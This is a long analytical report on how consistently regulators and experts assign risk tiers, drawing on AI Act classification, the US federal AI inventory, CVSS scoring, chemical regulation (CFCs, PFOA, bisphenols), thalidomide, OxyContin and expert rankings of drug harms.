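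*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) compared a language model's answers with a prepared answer key. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 on prohibited scenarios and 0.85 on high-risk ones. But the model had trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where the keywords in the description could change its answer. That would be a serious weakness in practice, because the person who writes the description often works for the company that wants the lower tier.

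Agreement with human experts may also mean very little. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had a recent model rate the 37 requirements that their experts had rated. The model agreed with the majority of experts on correctness and completeness every time, but so would a program that gave every requirement a high mark without reading it.

If all offices used the same model with the same instructions, they would probably classify AI uses much more consistently. But they would also all repeat any mistake the model made, and they would lose the disagreements between assessors that now reveal difficult cases.

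### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies all apply the same high-impact test, from memorandum M-25-21, and publish the results, so we can roughly compare how they apply it. In 2025, agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, and 215 of these (48%) were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although these belonged to categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

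Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and diagnosing patients is one of the presumed categories, so the department's large share does not show that its assessors are stricter. The 110 exceptions are better evidence of how agencies judge. Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact and argued another 110 out of the tier, or one in five of the 555 total. That rate could be reasonable, since the presumed categories are broad and will include some minor tools. It could also mean that agencies find the presumption easy to rebut. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but a panel could mix the 110 files with 110 from the high-impact group, remove the labels and see whether it reached the same decisions.

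The test applies to uses rather than tools, so two agencies can correctly put the same software in different tiers. One might use translation software for interviews that decide people's claims, and the other for translating leaflets. Different tiers are evidence of inconsistency only if both agencies use the software for the same job, and a short inventory entry may not show that.

Brookings' comparison of the 2024 and 2025 inventories is closer to a repeated test because it followed the same uses in the same agencies. But the definition changed between the two inventories, and at most 15 of the 32 downgrades might reflect a change in the system or in the agency's judgment rather than the new wording. The comparison can't show how many agencies would have answered differently under the old definition.

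### When the assessor has a stake in the answer

Unlike the people in these experiments, companies stand to gain by choosing one tier over another, and the AI Act leaves many of the judgements to them. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act makes providers and deployers partly responsible for assessing concrete risks, but that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

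A high-risk label is expensive. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. Among the German startups that appliedAI Institute for Europe examined, median total funding was below €2.5 million in every tier, so compliance could use up about a tenth or more of the money a typical startup had raised.

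This gives a company a reason to resolve doubts in its own favour. In the 2023 review, the correct tier was unclear for 42 systems. The high-risk share of the sample would have been 18% if the companies behind them had all chosen the low tier, and 58% if they had all chosen the high tier. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high tier when in doubt, to avoid trouble later. That is plausible for a large manufacturer with a legal department and a reputation to protect. A startup short of money may choose the low tier because it thinks an inspection is unlikely, particularly while the authorities have few staff.

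The exemption for listed systems in Article 6(3) makes this choice easier to act on, because providers decide whether their own systems qualify. When the Commission proposed ending the duty to register exempted systems, the EU's data protection board and supervisor (EDPB and EDPS) objected that this would create an "undesirable incentive" to misuse the exemption. Lawmakers kept the duty. Registration lets a competitor or journalist ask why one vendor exempted a type of product that another treats as high-risk, though the incentive to misuse the exemption remains.

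US agencies have a milder version of the same conflict. They don't sell their AI systems, but a high-impact label means more work for them. The official who has to rebut the presumption may also be the one who wanted the software.

Self-interest does not necessarily lower kappa, because two vendors who both understate the risks of their products will agree closely with each other. To detect this bias, assessors without a stake have to classify the same files without seeing the vendors' answers. If they put 30 of 100 uses in the high tier and the vendors put 15 there, the gap is worrying even if the vendors agree perfectly with each other.

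### How well do experts agree in related work?

People can agree on how to rank risks when they have good information and time to discuss it. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, had 218 risk managers rank the health and safety risks to students at a fictitious school, judging each risk as a whole, and also say how much each attribute of a risk mattered to them. Their rankings were similar, even though they did not always agree about which attributes were most important. Both individuals and groups agreed less on a set of "high-variance" risks.

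This is more encouraging than the AI experiments, but the conditions also made agreement much easier. Everyone worked from the same written summaries of the risks, and nobody had a product at stake. The managers also only had to rank the risks. A regulator has to choose a cutoff in that ranking, and people who agree completely on the ranking may still disagree about the cutoff.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Its experts gave 18 of 24 broad risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional precautions, so a top tier starting at 10% would contain most of the list. A 5% threshold would include all 24, even if organisations took practical steps to reduce the risks. With those steps, a 10% threshold would include only five.

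The researchers warned that small changes in how they described the levels of harm could move individual risks across the 10% line. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and severe damage to things such as democracy, so one expert might have imagined a pandemic and another a stock market crash.

The order near the top is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. These intervals are for the panel's average, so individual experts' answers varied more widely. A regulator who asked two of these experts instead of all 272 could easily get the opposite order.

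A closer comparison to tiers for AI uses is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity band. CVSS has detailed public instructions and many experienced users, which should help analysts rate the same flaw consistently.

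*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users. They answered some of the scoring questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Differences in training or profession can't explain this, because the same people changed their own ratings. Most users knew about CVSS's problems but still found it useful.

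CVSS users share a technical vocabulary and can often check an answer by examining the software. AI assessors have no similar way to check their answers to questions such as whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights, so they are unlikely to answer them more consistently than security analysts score vulnerabilities.

### What a proper test would look like

A regulator could measure how consistently assessors assign tiers within a few months. It would give several assessors the same set of complete files, similar to those it receives, with the vendor's name and proposed tier removed. Each assessor would classify every file independently. The assessors should come from the groups that will do the work, including inspectors, company lawyers and engineers, so that the regulator can see whether an inspector and an engineer disagree more than two inspectors do.

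The test should include both ordinary files and deliberately difficult ones, with separate results for each, because any scheme would look reliable on a sample full of spam filters and unreliable on one full of borderline cases.

It also needs more files than most studies so far have used. With 100 files, the kappa of 0.48 in the first example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.72, so the true agreement could be poor or fairly good. With 400 files, the interval narrows to about 0.36 to 0.60. An office that can't assess 400 files should at least publish the full table of answers, so readers can see how often the assessors agreed on the uses that any of them called high-risk.

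Before choosing a tier, assessors should record the facts they are relying on. If two assessors disagree about a fact, such as whether a recruiter really reads the applications, the office needs to collect better evidence. If they agree on the facts but still choose different tiers, it needs to rewrite the rule. The office could also test whether a decision tree or worked examples help by giving them to a randomly chosen half of the assessors. Comparing the two halves would avoid the practice effect that complicated Hanif and colleagues' result.

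Some assessors should classify the same files again after a few months, as the security analysts did. The office can then add the vendors' original tiers back to the data and compare them with the independent ones. If vendors chose the lower tier in most of the disagreements, clearer wording alone is unlikely to fix the problem, and the office should spend some of its limited review time on files that vendors have marked as low-risk.

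## Why were harmful chemicals classed as low concern?

Two assessors can agree on a rating and both be wrong. Many industrial chemicals have been in use long enough for people to see which low-concern ratings were mistaken. Some that were considered safe later damaged the ozone layer or built up in people's blood.

### How the 1976 Act sorted chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals, but in practice, scrutiny depended on a chemical's age. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep making them without a review. To order tests on a chemical, EPA had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large-scale production might expose many people or much of the environment.

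*Toxic Substances Control Act*, a 1994 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that EPA had reviewed about 2% of the 62,000 chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200. In 2006, GAO counted only five existing chemicals or chemical groups that EPA had banned or limited.

Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it. Only about 15% of these notices contained health or safety data. GAO explained that companies had no incentive to run tests that could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. EPA predicted a new chemical's toxicity from tests on molecules with similar structures. About 20% of notices went on to a full review. EPA dropped most of the others because it predicted low toxicity or expected little exposure.

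EDF, an environmental advocacy group, complained that EPA "equates lack of evidence of harm with evidence of no harm". The Act made this hard to avoid, because EPA often could not demand evidence of a chemical's risk unless it already had some.

The exposure estimates were also weak. A company could predict that it would make five tonnes of a solvent for one factory, then make 5,000 tonnes for household cleaners. It had to notify EPA again only if EPA had already issued a rule naming the change as a significant new use, and EPA issued such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

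### The 2016 reform and the law in 2026

In 2016, Congress began requiring EPA to reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts. Under the current text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, if EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. By contrast, Canada's questionnaire for government AI gives unknowns the lowest score.

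Existing chemicals stay on the market while they wait for review. EPA's *Highlights of Key Provisions in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* explains that EPA must assign high or low priority to each chemical it considers, and that high priority starts a full evaluation with a deadline. The law required at least 20 evaluations to be under way within three and a half years. EPA lists 42,578 chemicals as active in US commerce. If each evaluation took three years and EPA worked on 20 at a time, all of them would take more than 6,000 years. Most may not need a full evaluation, but EPA still has to decide which ones do.

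Reviewing new chemicals under the stricter default has been slow. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by a US law firm, reported a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June. In the first half of 2026, EPA found only 13 chemicals or microorganisms "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. It put every other one it finished reviewing in the "may present" category, which requires an order. A category that includes nearly everything does little to identify the most dangerous chemicals, although the orders can differ in strictness. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents manufacturers, counted 307 new chemicals that had been under review for a year or more as of January. Some of these may be safer than the products they would replace.

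EPA also has trouble defending its findings on existing chemicals. In September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down its rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026) report in *The East Fork Decision* that the court found EPA's analysis unsupported by substantial evidence. The court returned the rule and the finding to EPA for further review, so the ruling does not establish that the solvent is safe.

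In early 2026, both chambers of Congress held hearings on changing the Act, but then put the changes off. EPA's power to charge companies fees under the Act lasts until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought Congress might renew the fees before January but would probably leave the rest of the Act alone.

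### CFCs: stability mistaken for safety

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a great improvement. In 1930, the chemist Thomas Midgley showed that one was neither very poisonous nor flammable by inhaling it in front of an audience and blowing out a candle with it.

CFCs are also extremely stable, so almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. At the time, their stability looked like another advantage. In 1973, James Lovelock and his colleagues reported finding a CFC in the air all over the Atlantic and wrote that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

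A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in *Nature* where the gases went. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl). Each atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Assessors misjudged the chemical because they either left out persistence or counted it in the chemical's favour. Nobody in 1930 could reasonably have predicted the chlorine cycle, so the first assessment was not careless. The 1973 judgement is harder to defend because measurements by then showed that the gas was accumulating worldwide, and the researchers took the lack of a known mechanism for harm as evidence that there was none. CFCs would fit Klinke and Renn's Pandora's Box class.

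### PFOA: evidence in company files

PFOA belongs to a large family of synthetic chemicals called PFAS, many of which break down extremely slowly. DuPont began using PFOA to make Teflon in 1951, so PFOA was among the chemicals the 1976 Act left on the market.

Companies learned about PFOA's dangers long before regulators did. DuPont's researchers linked it to enlarged livers in animals in the early 1960s. In the late 1970s, 3M, which supplied the chemical, found fluorine compounds of this kind in its workers' blood. By 1981, DuPont had evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and in 1984 it found the chemical in tap water near its West Virginia plant. The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to report information suggesting a substantial risk. EPA alleged that DuPont had failed to do so, and DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

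The settlement of a separate lawsuit paid for a large study of people who lived near the plant. In 2011 and 2012, the study's scientists reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

The criteria that mattered here were persistence and build-up in the body. A female rat gets rid of half a dose of PFOA within hours, whereas a person needs about two to four years. A short study of female rats could therefore find little harm even though people who drank small amounts every day would accumulate far more. Better criteria would have helped only if EPA had also been able to see the evidence. Much of the evidence on PFOA existed but did not reach the agency, whereas nobody had worked out the danger of CFCs in 1930.

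Regulators still lack some basic data on PFAS. A 2023 EPA rule requires companies to report on the PFAS they have made or imported since 2011. The agency has postponed the reporting period several times, most recently to a date no later than 31 January 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond. In August 2026, the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the deadline forward (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

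### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Scientists have known since the 1930s that it can imitate the hormone oestrogen. After studies raised concern about low doses, Canada and the EU banned it from baby bottles around 2010, and many companies began selling "BPA-free" products.

Some manufacturers had switched from bisphenol A (BPA) to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have very similar molecules. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies in *Bisphenol S and F* (2015) and found that both substitutes had hormonal effects of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. Most of the studies used cells instead of live animals, so they were better evidence of a hazard than of actual harm to people.

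This mistake was easier to foresee than the other two, because comparing the structures of BPA and bisphenol S would have suggested that they might behave alike. But the bans named only BPA, so companies could replace it with a similar chemical that had less data on it. Bisphenol S was already on the US list of existing chemicals, so a company that switched to it did not have to submit it as a new one.

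The EU's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols that the EU has classified as hazardous in certain ways. This closes part of the gap, but the ban doesn't cover a related bisphenol until it has been classified. Experts also disagree about how dangerous BPA is. In 2023, the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, cut its safe daily intake for BPA by a factor of 20,000, while Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one.

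### How well can structure predict toxicity?

EPA assessed new chemicals by comparing them with chemicals of similar structure. It had a rare chance to check this method because the European Community required companies to submit a basic set of test results for new chemicals. In a joint study with the Community, EPA (1993) predicted the properties of up to 144 of these chemicals from their structure and compared the predictions with the test results.

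| Property | Agreement | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause mutations | 94% | Includes some missed positives |
| Biodegradability | 93% | Depends on how the two scales are matched |
| Short-term effects such as skin irritation | 78–88% | Varies by effect |
| Toxicity to fish | 82% | Danger more often overestimated |
| Toxicity to water fleas | 71% | Both directions about equally |
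| Solubility in water | 68% | Both directions |
| Vapour pressure | 63% | Both directions |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat instead of water | About 60% | Unreliable for some classes |
| General toxicity to the body | 57% | Danger more often underestimated |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A prediction of solubility counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten, while a prediction of general toxicity had to match exactly on a five-level scale. EPA underestimated the general toxicity of 41 chemicals, 26 of them by only one level. If those 26 predictions had counted as correct, agreement would have been at least 76%.

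The direction of the errors is more worrying, because EPA predicted low general toxicity for 27% of the chemicals when the tests supported a higher level, and made the opposite error for only 11%. EPA later told GAO that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous chemical. The joint study supports that claim for fish, but not for general toxicity in mammals, which is more relevant to human health.

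The mutation results show that tests can be wrong too. Predictions and tests initially agreed on 123 of 144 chemicals, or 85%. In 12 of the 21 disagreements, EPA suspected the tests had missed a real effect because they used methods known to be insensitive to that type of chemical. Counting those 12 as correct predictions gives the published figure of 94%. EPA's interpretation is reasonable, but the predictions being examined were its own.

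The study could not check predictions of some of the most serious harms. EPA had concerns about cancer, reproduction, development or the nervous system for 66 of 143 chemicals, but the European tests did not cover these effects. The method might also have missed PFOA. Assessors often estimate whether a chemical will build up in the body from how much more readily it dissolves in fat than in water, but the study found these predictions to be of limited value for ionic compounds. PFOA is ionic in the body, and it binds mainly to proteins instead of dissolving in fat.

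Later results were similarly mixed. Danish EPA (2001) estimated that its own structure-based models were about 70–85% accurate. A 2001 industry study that GAO described found highly accurate predictions for trout but errors in about a quarter of cases for algae. Analogy is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but it is a weak reason for clearing a chemical, especially one with no well-studied relatives.

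### One substance, several labels

Companies in the EU classify the hazards of most chemicals themselves and send the results to a public inventory. When the EU's chemicals agency opened the inventory, it acknowledged that some companies had classified the same substance differently and that it had not checked the quality of the entries (ECHA, 2012). Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) describe "numerous different classifications for most substances" in *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*.

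A few dissenters could produce that result, even though it sounds like near-total disagreement. If each company has a 2% chance of departing from the usual classification, a substance with 100 notifiers has an 87% chance of at least one different entry, while a substance with five has a 10% chance. A better measure would be how often two randomly chosen companies disagree about the same substance.

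Some differences between companies' labels for the same substance are justified. The Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *How to notify* (2024) points out that two companies' versions of a substance may contain different impurities. It also lists different interpretations of the data and of the classification rules, which are real inconsistencies. ECHA (2013) reminded companies that EU law requires them to "make every effort" to agree. But a company with the milder label has little commercial reason to change it, and the inventory does not normally show why the labels differ.

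### Glyphosate: hazard or risk?

In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". A year later, an expert panel run jointly by the WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

These statements can both be true. IARC judged the hazard, meaning whether glyphosate can cause cancer at some level of exposure. Its conclusion is not an estimate of the danger from eating a bowl of cereal. The other panel judged the risk from the small amounts left in food, so its conclusion does not cover a farm worker who sprays glyphosate every week.

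The distinction does not explain every disagreement about glyphosate. EFSA and ECHA also assessed the hazard, and neither found enough evidence to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. They considered unpublished industry studies that IARC excluded, and they interpreted some of the animal tumours differently. An AI regulator comparing two ratings should therefore first check whether the assessors were answering the same question, and then whether one of them misread the evidence.

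### False alarms and timely warnings

Saccharin is an example of an overestimated danger. After rats fed large amounts of the sweetener developed bladder tumours, US regulators proposed a ban in 1977. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label, and in 1981 a federal programme listed saccharin as a likely human carcinogen. Researchers later found that the tumours, though real, depended on features of rat urine that people do not share. The programme removed saccharin from its list in 2000, and Congress dropped the label.

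CFCs were misjudged at first, but they are also an example of a successful warning. The US banned most of their uses in aerosol sprays in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's paper and seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Regulators acted on a well-supported mechanism without waiting to measure the damage. CFCs stayed in refrigerators and foams, but the ban kept a large amount of gas out of the air. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production worldwide.

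### What missing data can show

A lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only if someone looked for harm in a way that would probably have found it. Suppose one in ten new chemicals of a certain type is harmful, and harmless ones always pass the tests. If a chemical passes a test that catches 90% of harmful ones, the chance that it is harmful falls from 10% to about 1%. If the test catches only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%. If nobody tests the chemical, the chance stays at 10%, even if its file contains no evidence of harm.

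Midgley's candle was a good test of flammability but could not have detected damage to the ozone layer. The regulator had little evidence about PFOA, partly because that evidence was in company files. Similarly, a hiring tool may have received no complaints because rejected applicants never learn that software ranked them.

Treating every gap as a sign of high risk also has drawbacks, as the backlog of new chemicals shows. In the 1993 study, EPA suggested a more selective approach, recommending that a repeated-dose animal test be considered where predictions were weak and exposure would be moderate or high. It also noted that the physical properties it predicted least accurately were among the cheapest to measure. An assessor can apply the same reasoning by recording "unknown" as a separate answer, then asking for the cheapest test that could change the tier.

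## How well have medicines and illegal drugs been ranked by harm?

Medicines usually get closer attention than industrial chemicals because people take them on purpose. Regulators have still misjudged some medicines badly. Researchers know a good deal about the harm illegal drugs do, but their legal classification hardly reflects it.

### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. The drug's main selling point was safety. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill in an overdose, but the company had found no dose of thalidomide that killed its laboratory rodents. West German pharmacies sold it without a prescription, and doctors in many countries recommended it to pregnant women who felt sick or could not sleep.

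Nobody had properly tested what thalidomide did to a fetus. The drug crosses the placenta and makes the embryo's cells destroy proteins needed for normal growth. Researchers worked out this mechanism only from 2010 onwards. The danger is greatest during about two weeks of early pregnancy, when a single tablet can be enough to cause harm. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies. Many had shortened or missing limbs, and a large share of the babies died in infancy. Its manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it in November 1961, days after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that it was linked to birth defects.

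The US avoided most of this harm largely because of Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in September 1960. At the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In February 1961, she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for months. She thought a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus, so she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, which the company did not have.

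Kelsey waited because the file contained no useful information about a group of people who would certainly take the drug, though she did not predict the missing limbs. Grünenthal had in effect rated severity by the risk of a fatal overdose and ignored vulnerability. Even an assessor who considered vulnerability could have missed the danger, because a test on pregnant mice might have shown no harm. Mice and rats are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or people.

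Kelsey's refusal did not protect everyone. Richardson-Merrell had already sent more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for a "trial" that did not need the FDA's permission, and at least 17 children in the US had thalidomide injuries. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules on trials and made companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug. US agencies can still exempt small AI pilots from the requirements for high-impact uses, so a pilot with thousands of participants would deserve the same suspicion as Richardson-Merrell's trial.

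### OxyContin

The FDA approved OxyContin, a painkiller from Purdue Pharma, in December 1995. The tablet releases oxycodone, an opioid, over 12 hours, so it can hold much more of the drug than an ordinary tablet. The original label said that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", but no clinical study had tested that belief.

The claim was plausible if the tablet was swallowed whole, because people who misuse opioids often want a rapid high and a whole tablet releases the drug slowly. But crushing the tablet destroys the slow release and delivers 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once. The main reason to doubt the claim was on the same label, which warned that crushing a tablet could release a dangerous dose.

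Purdue's sales staff told doctors that OxyContin was less prone to abuse than other opioids. The drug's annual sales rose from under $50 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000. In 2001, after widespread reports of abuse and overdose, the FDA removed a sentence from the label suggesting that the drug carried a lower risk of abuse. In 2007, a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the drug's risks.

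Oxycodone was already in the strictest US class for drugs that doctors may prescribe, but the label's estimate of the likelihood of abuse was wrong because it was based on how patients were supposed to take the tablet. An assessor could have found the flaw by crushing a tablet with a spoon. Assessors can easily make the same mistake with an AI system if they consider only its intended purpose.

### How the law classes illegal drugs

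The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into three classes, which set the penalties. Possessing a Class A drug such as heroin can lead to seven years in prison, a Class B drug such as cannabis to five, and a Class C drug to two. The Act requires the government's advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, to look for misuse with "harmful effects sufficient to constitute a social problem", but gives no criteria for separating one class from another. Ministers must consult the council but don't have to follow its advice.

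The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 has five schedules and three main criteria: the drug's potential for abuse, whether it has a currently accepted medical use, and how much dependence it causes. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and includes heroin, LSD and most cannabis. Fentanyl kills far more Americans than heroin does, but it is in Schedule II because hospitals use it. The Act leaves out alcohol and tobacco. *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* argues that both the schedules and the criteria are incomplete. It also notes that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency, has made the scheduling decisions since 1973.

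The medical criterion can keep a drug in Schedule I because, as Broman (2026) points out, that status makes it harder to study the drug's possible benefits and so to show that it has a medical use.

### Twenty drugs in one day

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) attempted to score harm explicitly. In June 2010, an independent committee of experts met for one day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, which the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had drawn up the year before. David Nutt had been a senior government adviser on drugs until the home secretary sacked him in 2009 over his public views on drug harms.

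Nine criteria covered harm to users, including death, physical damage, dependence, mental impairment, and the loss of jobs, homes and relationships. The other seven covered harm to others: injury, crime, environmental damage, family problems, damage abroad, economic cost and harm to the community.

On each criterion, the experts scored the most harmful drug 100, and zero meant no harm. A drug scored 50 was supposed to be half as harmful as the one scored 100. If experts can really judge such ratios, they can weight the scores and add them, which would not make sense with scores that only ranked the drugs.

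The group set the weights by swing weighting, comparing the worst drugs on different criteria. For physical harm to users, it gave the most weight, 100, to indirect deaths, such as those from cancer or road accidents, and 80 to deaths from the drug's direct toxicity. After the group compared all the criteria and scaled the weights to add up to 100, these two became 6.4 and 5.1. Economic cost had the largest weight, 12.8, and the seven criteria on harm to others had 54 in total.

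| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

The correlation between the total scores and the UK's legal classes was 0.04, which means there was practically no relationship.

The total score mixes harm per user with harm to the whole country. The criteria for users describe harm to an individual, but most of the criteria for others depend partly on how many people take the drug. Far more people drink than use heroin, so alcohol's first place does not mean that a glass of wine is more dangerous than an injection of heroin. The total probably also counts some harm twice, because economic cost includes the cost of crime, which has its own criterion.

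Small changes to the weights would not move alcohol from first place. It got 57% of the possible points for harm to users and 85% of those for harm to others, while crack got 80% and 31%. Crack would overtake alcohol only if harm to users made up about 69% of the total weight instead of 46%, though someone who cared mainly about users could reasonably choose such a weight.

The study checked some scores against outside data. Its scores for direct toxicity correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with death statistics for five drugs, and its scores for dependence correlated at 0.95 with a US survey, also for five drugs. With so few drugs, one extreme case such as heroin can produce a correlation close to 1. Across 12 drugs, toxicity scores correlated at only 0.66 with lethal doses. Direct toxicity and dependence also carry only 11 of the 100 points of weight. The experts had much less data on social harms,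 although harm to others accounts for 46 of alcohol's 72 points.

### Do the repeats confirm the ranking?

Several other panels have used nearly the same method. The table combines Broman's results with a comparison from *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026).

| Panel | Experts | Three most harmful drugs, in order | Correlation with US scores |
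|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | 15 | Alcohol, heroin, crack cocaine | 0.87 |
| EU, 2015 | 40 | Alcohol, heroin, crack cocaine | 0.85 |
| Australia, 2019 | 25 | Alcohol, crystal methamphetamine, heroin | 0.89 |
| New Zealand, 2023 | 23 | Alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids | 0.72 |
| US, 2026 | 17 | Fentanyl, methamphetamine, crack cocaine | – |

The panels agree much less about the middle of the list. Cannabis ranked eighth in the UK and the EU, 13th in Australia and sixth in New Zealand. These differences would matter to a government drawing a line between two classes in that part of the list.

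The EU and UK panels agree most closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between their overall scores, but their agreement is the least convincing because they gave exactly the same score in 293 of 320 cases. According to the published account, nobody had told the European experts the British scores beforehand. Some matches are easy to explain, such as zeros for drugs that cause no harm of a particular kind. Still, two groups working independently on a scale from 0 to 100 would be very unlikely to choose so many identical numbers. The panels differed more on the weights, with crime getting 10.2 in the UK and 2.9 in the EU.

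The panels also shared organisers. Nutt and Lawrence Phillips, another leader of the 2010 study, guided the European experts through the method. Nutt helped run the Australian workshop, and Phillips ran the American one. Nutt and the two other Australian facilitators also co-wrote *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* with Crossin, Cleland and colleagues. Näslund and colleagues think the results of the five studies they compared were probably more consistent because one senior author was involved in all of them. The Australian facilitators did not score the drugs, but they could still influence what the scores meant.

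Some American experts wanted to score the harm to each user separately from the number of users. Phillips explained that earlier panels had considered the two together, and the Americans did the same. But *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) had defined harm to users as harm to one average user, however many people took the drug. The two countries' scores, which have a correlation of 0.89, therefore have different meanings.

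Accounting for the number of users can change a drug's ranking considerably. When Bonomo and colleagues adjusted harm to users for the number of people taking each drug, cannabis rose from 13th place to fourth, and fentanyls fell from near the top to 17th. A Canadian panel considered the number of users on every criterion and gave methamphetamine a score of 19, compared with 84 in the US. Patterns of use differ between the two countries, but differing definitions of harm probably explain part of the gap.

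A different method provides better evidence of validity. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* surveyed 101 German addiction specialists by questionnaire instead of holding a workshop. Their ranking correlated at 0.73 with the EU panel's. They put crack, methamphetamine and heroin at the top and alcohol fourth, which supports the idea that these four drugs are among the most harmful, but not that alcohol comes first. The specialists may have read much of the same research as the panels, so this agreement is not fully independent.

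Näslund and colleagues also found that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave ratings close to those of the expert panels. GPT-4 may have learned those ratings from the panels' published papers, so its agreement adds little support for the panels' ratings.

### Can one number describe a drug's harm?

In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011), Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson called such rankings "fundamentally flawed". According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), they argued that scientists alone should not decide how to weigh dependence against overdose deaths or corruption. They also thought it misleading to combine harm to users with harm to society, because national drug policies aim to reduce harm to society.

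Their most important argument was that a drug's harm depends on policy as well as on the chemical. Some of heroin's harm comes from dirty needles and uncertain doses, which a different policy could change. In the UK study, the criterion on lost jobs and homes also included criminal records and imprisonment, so changing the law could change a drug's score even if its effects on the body stayed the same. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how each harm would change under it, which a score for current harm cannot show.

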